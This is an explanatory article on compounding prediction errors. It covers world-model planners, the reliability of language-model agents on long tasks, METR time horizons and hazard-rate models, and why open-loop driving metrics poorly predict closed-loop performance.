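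The planner reached the 76% success rate by using subgoals, which are intermediate targets that each lay within the five-step rollout. These subgoals came from an expert's run of the same episode, which a robot in operation wouldn't have, and finding good subgoals without an expert remains an open problem. Subgoals alone weren't enough, since a planner with an untrained predictor and the same kind of subgoals succeeded in under 1% of runs in a smaller comparison.

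World models can also choose among actions that a policy proposes. Alrasheed and colleagues had π₀, a policy that acts on camera images and written instructions, propose eight action sequences at each step. The world model picked the one predicted to come closest to the next subgoal. Success across 16 tasks rose from 65% for the policy alone to 77%. On four tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero with or without the world model, because choosing among proposals can't help when all of them are poor.

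### Which prediction errors change the decision

A planner only needs to rank its candidate plans correctly, so some prediction errors do no harm. If an error changes every plan's score by the same amount, the planner still picks the same plan. Errors about things that don't affect the score are harmless too.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task, such as the agent's position and whether it has the key. The other six describe irrelevant colours and moving objects. Wang and colleagues added noise to a perfect model, in one version only to the irrelevant numbers and in another mostly to the relevant ones. The total prediction errors of these two versions differed by only 1%, but planning succeeded 97% of the time with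 the first and 37% with the second.

Which errors matter also depends on the task. In the original task, noise in one of the colours made no difference. When that colour showed which of two goals was safe, the same noise lowered success from 97% to 82%.

A model with a small average error can also make a single error that causes planning to fail. Wang and colleagues trained a network on random movements, which seldom included picking up the key to the door. The network's average errors were small, but it predicted that the agent would still have no key after picking it up. The door therefore stayed shut in every imagined rollout, and the planner never reached the goal.

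Wang and colleagues propose measuring only the errors in the relevant numbers. Across the 48 models with artificial noise, this measure ranked the models by planning success almost perfectly. It didn't work for the seven trained networks, where the one with the smallest relevant error succeeded in only 4% of runs. That network had been trained without the irrelevant numbers, and its rollouts drifted away from the states it had learned from. Low error in the relevant numbers is therefore not enough if the model becomes unstable when it receives its own predictions.

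In Push-T, Pandya tested whether the planner failed because it considered poor actions or because it scored actions inaccurately. Scoring the candidates with the simulator instead of the model raised the block's overlap with the target by 12.2 percentage points. Using simulator states to generate the initial proposals produced no detectable gain. The model also overestimated the chosen plans, predicting an average of 10.9 pixels of progress when the actual average was 1.2.

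Pandya, like Alrasheed and colleagues, identifies scoring as a weak point, but they describe different problems. Alrasheed and colleagues found that distance was a poor score even when predictions were exact. Pandya kept the same cost formula but replaced the predicted states with true ones, so the 12.2 points measure harm from prediction errors.

### Training for the comparisons a planner makes

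One way to fix a planner's poor scoring function is to learn a better one. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a value function to score imagined states, along with a network to improve action sequences, and leaves the world model unchanged. Any difference in success must therefore come from how the planner scores and improves its rollouts.

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model itself learns. It starts with LeWorldModel, a compact world model that planners usually search using the distance between latent states. It replaces one-step training with multi-step prediction and trains an extra network to estimate whether one state can be reached from another within a given number of steps.

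The labels for this network come from recorded runs. If one state appears 12 steps after another, the pair is labelled reachable for any limit of 12 steps or more, and unreachable for any lower limit. The network therefore has to learn how many steps separate two states, not just whether they belong to the same run. The planner can also use these estimates directly, by favouring candidates that pass through a state from which the goal seems reachable in the remaining steps.

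Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on two navigation tasks, one of them Wall:

| Method | TwoRoom | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Further training with the original method | 84.8% | 52.8% |
| Multi-step prediction only | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| Reachability only | 92.4% | 60.0% |
| Both | 93.2% | 74.8% |
| Both, with reachability also used in planning | 98.0% | 83.6% |

Multi-step prediction helped most on Wall and reachability helped most on TwoRoom, so neither faulty predictions nor a misleading distance alone explains the failures on both tasks. The gain from multi-step training fits the Meta-World results, where training over five steps also did better than training over one. On a version of Push-T where LeWorldModel already succeeded in about 91% of runs, the full method made no difference.

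The reachability labels can be wrong because a recorded run may take 12 steps between two states when a shorter route exists. The network would then learn that the shorter route is impossible. Li and colleagues suggest combining evidence from several runs to reduce such errors.

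## Language-model agents: when step accuracy changes during the task

A language model also predicts each token from those it has already written, so an early mistake stays in its input for the rest of the answer. In a 2023 talk, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that such models must therefore drift into error as their answers get longer. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

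This is the formula pⁿ again, with its assumptions of a constant error rate and no repair. Neither assumption fits ordinary text well.

Many errors do no lasting harm. A proof can contain a clumsy phrase or an abandoned attempt and still be correct. For the formula to work, e must count only the tokens that permanently rule out a correct answer. If the model can repair its reasoning, the chance that it is on track no longer falls towards zero as steps are added. Suppose that at each step, correct reasoning goes wrong with probability 1% and the model corrects wrong reasoning with probability 20%. In the long run, the reasoning is on track 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01) = 95% of the time.

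The risk also varies from token to token. After "Shakesp", the next token is almost certain, while the choice of method for a proof may determine whether the proof succeeds. If a 1,000-token answer contains 20 real decisions and the model gets each right 99% of the time, the answer is correct 82% of the time. Even if errors are never corrected, the chance of a flawless run shrinks to zero only if the hazard rates of all the steps add up to infinity. Even then, the decline can be slow. With a hazard rate of 1% at the first step, 1%/2 at the second, 1%/3 at the third and so on, about 87% of runs would still be flawless after a million steps.

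LeCun's conclusion follows for tasks where every step must be correct, errors are never repaired, and the hazard rate stays above some fixed positive level. But that level depends on the model and the task, so finding out how long a task has to be before the conclusion matters requires measurement.

### Near-perfect first steps

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-sum task, which tests only execution, for such measurements. In the first experiment, each turn gave the model one word, and the model had to reply with the new total without writing out its reasoning. They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, on 100 sequences each.

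All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of runs would have had no mistakes by then. For half the runs to contain a mistake, the chance of a first mistake in runs that have had none so far must average about 4.5% per turn.

The first turn may be a poor guide to the others, though. The total starts at zero, so the right first answer is the value of the word, and the turn mostly tests lookup. Sinha and colleagues found that models were much more accurate at looking up values or adding numbers separately than at doing both together, so some of the rise in the hazard rate probably happens between turns one and two.

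Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even when a smaller model from the same family was just as accurate on the first turn, so a one-turn benchmark would not have shown the difference.

### Errors in the context

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Because this measure covers only the update, carrying an old error forward doesn't fully explain the fall. The growing length of the context or the mistakes in it could have caused the fall.

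Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlling what share were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the first turn even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone does some harm. It fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

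A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and after a string of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a plausible continuation. The same tendency lets a model pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, got worse as the injected errors increased, though they were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem, but deleting the earlier turns from the context reduced it.

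Earlier errors had little effect on the accuracy of thinking models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. The Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards correct results rather than likely continuations, and because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works through each turn afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which a prompt can bring out in other models, did not make accuracy independent of earlier errors.

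### What self-conditioning can't explain

Self-conditioning can't lower the chance of a flawless run, because a model's context contains none of its own errors until it makes the first one.

Sinha and colleagues counted a run as lost at its first mistake, so self-conditioning did not cause Qwen3-32B to lose more than half its runs within 15 turns. The remaining possible causes are the longer context and the harder sums after turn one. In the injection experiment, the case with a correct history comes closest to measuring the hazard rate, since it shows how often a model errs after 99 turns without a mistake. By that measure, the largest models' hazard rate was near zero even at turn 100.

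The effect does matter for tasks that tolerate some mistakes. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of slipping at each step of a 50-step task. One slip in ten ruins the task, and the agent repairs the rest, so it finishes 90% of its tasks. If the first slip raises the rate to 20% for the remaining steps, the share of flawless runs stays at 36%, but the share of completed tasks drops to 70% because the extra slips ruin tasks the agent would otherwise have rescued.

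Sinha and colleagues also report signs of self-conditioning in three agent benchmarks, ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop. Agents in such tasks can often recover from a wrong click or a useless search, so self-conditioning may reduce the number of tasks they complete as well as their accuracy on individual steps.

Thinking also lets a model do more within a single turn. In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six words, while R1, the thinking model built from it, managed more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If every mistake is fatal, GPT-5's result requires an average error rate of about 0.01% per word. The rate per token was probably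 even lower, because GPT-5 probably wrote several tokens for each word, so LeCun's e can be very small, at least for simple addition.

### A half-life for agents

Because real tasks don't divide into equal steps, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. The agent may need much less time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it would succeed half the time. To find the horizon, METR runs the model on a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time.

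*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* proposes a simple explanation for the shape of these curves. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of human work. If T is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T),

the formula for radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that can do Monday's work half the time can do both Monday's and Tuesday's a quarter of the time. It makes no difference whether we treat an hour's task as one piece or as six pieces of ten minutes, provided that a failure in any piece fails the whole.

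Ord compared this exponential curve with METR's by eye, without a statistical test, on early 2025 data from six agents. The exponential fitted some agents better and others worse. Overall it fitted about as well, with one adjustable number instead of two. It also predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which was within the margin of error.

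People didn't fit the curve as well. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was above 20%. People may be better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. The data may also have mixed stronger and weaker people, in which case the weaker ones would fail on the shorter tasks and the stronger ones would account for most successes on the long ones.

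### The case for a falling hazard rate

Later results for AI agents also depart from the exponential. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (reported by tdo, 2025, in *tdko's Shortform*). A constant hazard rate would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. One way to match both estimates is a hazard rate that falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the time, halving whenever the time grows eightfold. The two curves make very different predictions for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon.

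| Success rate | Task length, constant hazard | Task length, falling hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 minutes | 14 seconds |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 10% | 7 h 35 min | about 14 hours |

An agent with a falling hazard rate completes more very long tasks than its half-life implies, but it also fails far more often on short ones. For 99% reliability, tasks would have to be about one-eighth as long as the exponential model suggests. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

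The gap between 25 and 44 minutes isn't conclusive. Both of METR's horizons come from the same fitted curve, so their ratio depends on how steep that curve is. METR (2026) later estimated that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, or even 50% longer, and that leaving out tasks of more than eight hours would shorten the 50% horizons by 10–15%. If those corrections applied to GPT-5, the middle values would make its 80% horizon about 25% of its 50% horizon, and the most extreme values would remove the gap.

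Repeated attempts at the same task give better evidence. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task, so if every task had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed all six times on only one in 64. The 50% average therefore mostly reflects a mixture of tasks GPT-5 could do and tasks it couldn't.

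Such a mixture makes the pooled hazard rate fall even if the rate within each task is constant, as with the easy and hard tasks earlier. It also changes what to expect from Monday's and Tuesday's work. If the agent can do the kind of work both days involve, it may well finish both, but if it can't, a second attempt won't help much.

The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. If the hazard rate were constant, an agent that succeeds on 95% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of 30-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was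 therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them about as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. But the trend is much better established than any single horizon, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

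### Does success fall faster than independent errors predict?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou's *Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes that agents do worse on long tasks than pⁿ predicts, which would mean a rising hazard rate. They tested ten models with downloadable weights on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, with three attempts at each. They sorted the tasks by how long they take a human: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours.

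To predict success on longer tasks, Khanal and colleagues treat a medium task as two short ones in a row and a long task as four. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% for long ones, but it scored 22.2%. Mistral Nemo scored 12.1% on medium tasks, against a prediction of 28.6%. They make this comparison only for these two models, and the next table extends it to all ten. Its predictions for the longest tasks are based on eight times as many steps as a short task. That is probably too few, since they allow up to 60 steps for the longest tasks and their sample short task takes four to six.

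| Tasks | Steps relative to short tasks | Average predicted success | Average measured success | Models above the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 2× | 62% | 60% | 4 of 10 |
| Long | 4× | 46% | 51% | 8 of 10 |
| Very long | 8× | 29% | 52% | 10 of 10 |

Overall, success fell more slowly than pⁿ, the success rate expected if step errors were independent. Medium tasks were slightly harder than predicted, but by less than the uncertainty in most models' scores. Most models did better than predicted on long tasks, and all of them did on very long tasks.

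The paper's explanation also contains a mistake. Khanal and colleagues argue that errors are positively correlated, because a confused agent tends to stay confused, and that this correlation makes success fall faster. With step accuracy held fixed, it makes success fall more slowly, as with the procedure planners. If two steps each fail with probability ε and their failures have covariance c, the chance that both succeed is (1 − ε)² + c, so a positive c raises it. The derivation in the paper's appendix has the wrong sign for this effect.

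They also cite a rise in early failures on longer tasks. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones, and for DeepSeek V3 the share rose from 2% to 11%. These figures suggest that the longer tasks are harder from the start, which would not be the case if each were just several short tasks in a row.

How much performance drops on longer tasks depends on the kind of work. In coding, the average share of a task that the models completed fell from 90% on short tasks to 44% on very long ones. In document processing, it fell only from 74% to 71%. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need four to eight actions from an agent, while coding tasks of similar length need 15 to 25.

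Success on short tasks is still an unreliable guide to success on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B had success rates of 76% and 75% on short tasks, but 34% and 55% on very long ones.

### How long runs go wrong

A more controlled experiment gives better evidence that the hazard rate can rise. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on artificial tasks whose length could be set exactly. In one task, the agent had to follow a chain of links and could see the next link only by inspecting the current one. The table gives the success rates of the four models that solved all or nearly all of the four-step chains.

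| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

If the hazard rate were constant, the success rate at 16 steps would be the square of the rate at eight. For Qwen2.5-72B that would be 75%, far above the 13% it achieved. The published rates are consistent with about 15 runs each, so they are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Either the later steps were more likely to fail, or each step was harder in a longer chain.

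Mittal nevertheless finds that a constant hazard rate fits best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, with most of the evidence coming from three simpler task families. Mittal also argues that the rate rises during a run, because average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. However, that average appears to include steps after the first error, which typically came about a third of the way through. The fall may therefore show what happens to runs that have already failed, as with the turn accuracy in the running sum.

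An average step accuracy can also make success on whole tasks look too unlikely. Mittal reports a mean accuracy of 61% per step and projects a success rate of 42% on eight-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks. If every step succeeded independently with 61% probability, the eight-step rate would be only 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The projections make sense if they average separate curves for each combination of model and task, where some combinations fail almost at once and about a quarter almost never fail.

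Mittal also tried to find out whether the number of steps or the length of the context lowered success. When the models were given a shortened history, success fell faster as the number of steps grew. This seems to conflict with the running-sum experiment, where deleting earlier turns reduced self-conditioning. The results probably differ because of what the deleted text contained. Removing old errors helps, but a program that simply cuts the oldest text can also remove notes that the agent needs later.

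Extra notes did not help much either. Khanal and colleagues gave their agents a scratchpad for important observations, and the program showed these notes to the agents again at every step. On the two longer groups of tasks, no model completed more of its work with the scratchpad, and six of the ten completed less. Writing and rereading the notes used up steps and space in the context.

In 21% of Mittal's runs, the model at least once wrote an action in a form the program couldn't read, and this happened more often in longer tasks. Khanal and colleagues looked for moments when an agent's choice of tools suddenly became erratic, and found them in 19% of DeepSeek V3's very long runs but almost never in those of weaker models. They suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes go wrong. But they haven't yet checked their detector against runs labelled by people,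 so it may also flag ordinary exploration.

### Time horizons in late 2026

All these experiments used models well behind the current ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour was the longest in March 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023. In May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

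At 131 days per doubling, a one-hour horizon would grow to 16 hours in about 17 months. On the half-life model, the chance of failure per minute of human work would then fall from about 1.2% to 0.07%. A fixed error rate per step could not produce this trend, which shows the extent to which better models can raise the limit LeCun described.

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would still fail half of its 16-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate would put its 80% horizon at about five hours and its 99% horizon at 14 minutes. With the falling hazard rate that matched GPT-5's estimates, the 80% horizon would be about three hours and the 99% horizon less than two minutes. Nobody has shown that either curve fits the newest models, so these figures mainly show how much the 80% and 99% horizons depend on the choice of curve.

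The horizons also come from self-contained tasks that a program can score, and METR notes that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the result as a whole. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

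*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the methods, because the extrapolations rely on a separate index of benchmark scores and the companies measured different tasks. The rest could come from a difference in error rates or from work that is harder to specify or score, and we can't tell which from a success rate alone.

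## Why scores on recorded data can mislead: open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

METR measures time horizons in closed-loop runs, where the agent's actions change what happens next. Self-driving researchers can test a planner the same way in a simulator, but they can also score it more easily against recordings of human drivers, which is open-loop evaluation. Many planners have both kinds of score, so we can check how well open-loop results predict closed-loop ones.

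### The two tests

A common open-loop test uses nuScenes, a collection of real drives recorded with cameras and other sensors. The planner proposes three-second paths, and the test averages their distances from the human driver's positions after one, two and three seconds. Researchers call this average the displacement error or L2 error, and lower is better.

The simulator nuPlan runs closed-loop tests on scenes from 1,300 hours of real driving. Each test lasts 15 seconds, and the planner replans as the simulated car moves (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, 2023). The other vehicles either replay their recorded routes or react by keeping a safe distance from the vehicle in front. The score, from 0 to 100, combines progress, safety margins, speed-limit compliance and comfort. Causing a collision or leaving the road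 usually reduces it to zero.

Bench2Drive, another closed-loop test, runs in the CARLA simulator, which generates artificial camera images. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with a hazardous situation (Guo, Wu and colleagues, *iPad*, 2025). The driving score for a route is the share completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (a factor of 0.6) and runs a red light (0.7) scores 42%. The success rate is the share of routes completed in time and without violations.

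### A small steering error

Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide travels at 10 metres per second down the middle of a straight lane 3.5 metres wide, with 80 centimetres to spare on each side. The planner copies the human driver perfectly, except that it always steers 0.1 degrees too far to the left. If the axles are 2.7 metres apart, the car turns left by about 0.37 degrees per second. Its heading error grows steadily, so its distance from the human's path grows with the square of the time.

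| Time | Distance from the human's path |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 cm |
| 2 seconds | 13 cm |
| 3 seconds | 29 cm |
| 5 seconds | 81 cm |
| 10 seconds | 3.2 m |

The open-loop score is the average of the first three distances, 15 centimetres, which would be an excellent result on nuScenes. It stays at 15 centimetres however long the recording is, because each prediction starts from the human's position. In a closed-loop test, each prediction starts from where the planner has driven the car. If the planner never corrects its course, the car crosses the lane marking after about five seconds.

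Two other planners could make steering errors of the same size and drive much better. One steers 0.1 degrees too far to the left or right at random, ten times a second. Most of these errors cancel out, and after five seconds the car is typically 13 centimetres off course. The other has the constant bias but steers back by 0.5 degrees for every metre it strays from the middle of the lane, and straightens up as it returns. It settles 20 centimetres from the middle. A scorer that measures only steering error, and only while the recorded car is in the middle of its lane, gives all three planners the same score.

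### Four causes of disagreement

Guan and colleagues list four reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. One is that open-loop tests cover only the situations the human driver reached, so they miss errors that build up. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the example of a planner that drives slightly too slowly. Over four seconds, this has little effect. On a longer route, the car may miss a green light, wait through the red one, fall further behind and run out of time.

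Displacement error also counts safe alternatives as mistakes, much as exact-match scoring does for written plans. It can even give a dangerous path a better score than a safe one. Suppose half of all drivers pass two metres to the left of an obstacle's centre and half pass two metres to the right. A planner that always passes on the left matches half the drivers exactly and is four metres away from the others, so its average squared error is 8. A planner that drives straight into the obstacle is always two metres away, so its average squared error is 4.

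Recorded traffic also can't respond to the planner. Wang and colleagues point out that if the planner's car cuts in closely in front of a recorded vehicle, that vehicle continues on its route, so the manoeuvre may look safe. In a reactive simulator, the other driver might brake or swerve and cause a new hazard.

The remaining cause is that the car may not follow the planned path exactly when a controller turns it into steering and braking. The plan's distance from a recording doesn't include these errors, but they affect the closed-loop score, as does the simulator's physics.

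### Early evidence from CARLA

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer from camera images, varying the training data, network size, loss and other settings. They tested each network at several points in its training, each time on 25 trips through a simulated town with traffic. They then compared the squared steering error on recordings with the share of trips completed, leaving out the half of the results with the largest errors.

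With recordings from a forward-facing camera, the strength of the correlation between steering error and success was only 0.39, so steering error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success. The strength rose to 0.54 when the recordings included random disturbances to the expert's driving, and to 0.77 when they included images from cameras facing 30 degrees to either side. Both changes test the network on images it might receive after leaving the expert's path.

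Other error measures helped too. Absolute error had a correlation of 0.61, and checking only whether the network steered left, right or straight gave 0.65. Codevilla and colleagues also added up errors over successive moments, which should expose a constant steering bias. This did not improve the correlation, so a constant bias was probably not the main problem in their networks.

Of two networks with similar steering errors, one completed most trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A brief mistake at a junction can end a trip without changing the average error much. On a separate set of real recordings, one network chose the right manoeuvre 78% of the time overall but only 32% in turns.

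Engineers often use open-loop error to choose between versions of a planner. In six of 12 such comparisons, the network with the lowest squared error was also the one that drove best. Choosing by error relative to the size of the correct steering angle picked out the best-driving network in ten of the 12.

### When better imitation goes with worse driving

On nuPlan, Dauner and colleagues found that planners with higher open-loop scores tended to have lower closed-loop scores. Their open-loop test compares planned and recorded paths over eight seconds and converts the errors to a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

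| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a simple formula more than 20 years old. The car follows the centre of its lane, speeds up towards a target speed and slows down behind other vehicles. PDM-Closed simulates several variations of this rule and picks the best. The next four planners are learned. PDM-Open, which had the best open-loop score, receives the centre line of the route and the car's recent motion but no information about other traffic. Across the first six planners, the rank correlation between the open-loop score and the score with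 reactive traffic is −0.77.

In one scene, IDM chose a different lane from the human, which lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but in simulation it began to extrapolate its own errors within half a second and eventually left the road.

Changing a single planner could also move its open-loop and closed-loop scores in opposite directions. Cutting IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its closed-loop score with reactive traffic from 77 to 54. Adding the car's past motion to the inputs of a version of PDM-Open without the centre line raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its closed-loop score with reactive traffic from 51 to 38.

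PDM-Hybrid doubles PDM-Closed's open-loop score, from 42 to 84, without changing how the car drives. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each planned path. PDM-Hybrid keeps PDM-Closed's path for those two seconds and uses a network to adjust the rest. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the whole path, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the reactive score fell to 58.

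*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, reports the same weakness in learned planners. It also warns that the simulator may give IDM an advantage, because the reactive traffic follows a similar formula. This similarity can't explain most of IDM's lead, since IDM did about as well when the traffic was replayed from recordings.

### Planners that hardly use their cameras

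In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that a planner can do well on nuScenes without any view of the road. Their small network, Ego-MLP, receives only the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate, and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two much more complex planners that use cameras. They also measured how often the planned paths crossed the edge of the road, which the usual scores don't measure.

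| Planner | L2 error | Paths crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 2.5% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| Straight ahead at the current speed | 0.83 m | 8.6% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 1.9% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 3.8% |

In 73.9% of the data, the car drives straight ahead, so its current motion usually predicts its next few seconds well. The camera-based planners matched Ego-MLP only when they also received the car's current motion, and they seem to have relied on it heavily. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything around the car, but its planned paths hardly got worse. Changing the speed it received altered the paths greatly.

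UniAD without motion data had about three times Ego-MLP's displacement error, which measures distance from the human's path, yet it left the road less often. Ranking planners by displacement error alone would put Ego-MLP ahead and miss that it left the road more often.

Harder recordings can reveal such a planner's weakness even in an open-loop test. Guo and colleagues list results on Bench2Drive for AD-MLP, an earlier planner that also ignores its cameras. It had the largest L2 error in their comparison, 3.64 metres, and completed none of the routes successfully. Among planners that do use cameras, L2 error was a poorer guide to success on the routes. UniAD had an error of 0.73 metres and completed 16% of routes, while TCP-traj had an error of 1.70 metres and completed 30%.

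### Scoring the consequences of a plan

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a test that uses real recordings but doesn't measure distance from the human's path. The planner receives the sensor data once and commits to a four-second path. A program then simulates the car following this path while the other vehicles continue on their recorded routes. The score, called PDMS, is

NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

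NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. EP measures progress relative to what a rule-based planner could safely achieve, TTC checks that the car never comes too close to a collision, and C measures comfort. A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and passes every other check scores 92%, but it would score zero if it caused a collision with a pedestrian.

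The benchmark also leaves out easy scenes. Before this filtering, a car that kept its speed and direction scored 79% and human drivers scored 91%. Afterwards the scores were 22% and 95%, so a planner can no longer do well by extrapolating the car's current motion.

In tests on nuPlan, PDMS matched closed-loop results better than the older displacement-based score. But NAVSIM is still an open-loop test because the planner acts only once. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the test always starts near the expert's position and so misses compounding errors. It also introduces NAVSIM v2, which adds a second stage with artificial images of the scene. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), these images depend on what the planner did in the first stage, which brings the test closer to closed-loop evaluation.

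### How well NAVSIM predicts closed-loop driving

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues compared published NAVSIM and Bench2Drive results. They collected data on 15 planners, but only eight had the scores needed for the main comparison.

| Planner | NAVSIM score (PDMS) | No collision (NC) | Progress (EP) | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
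| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

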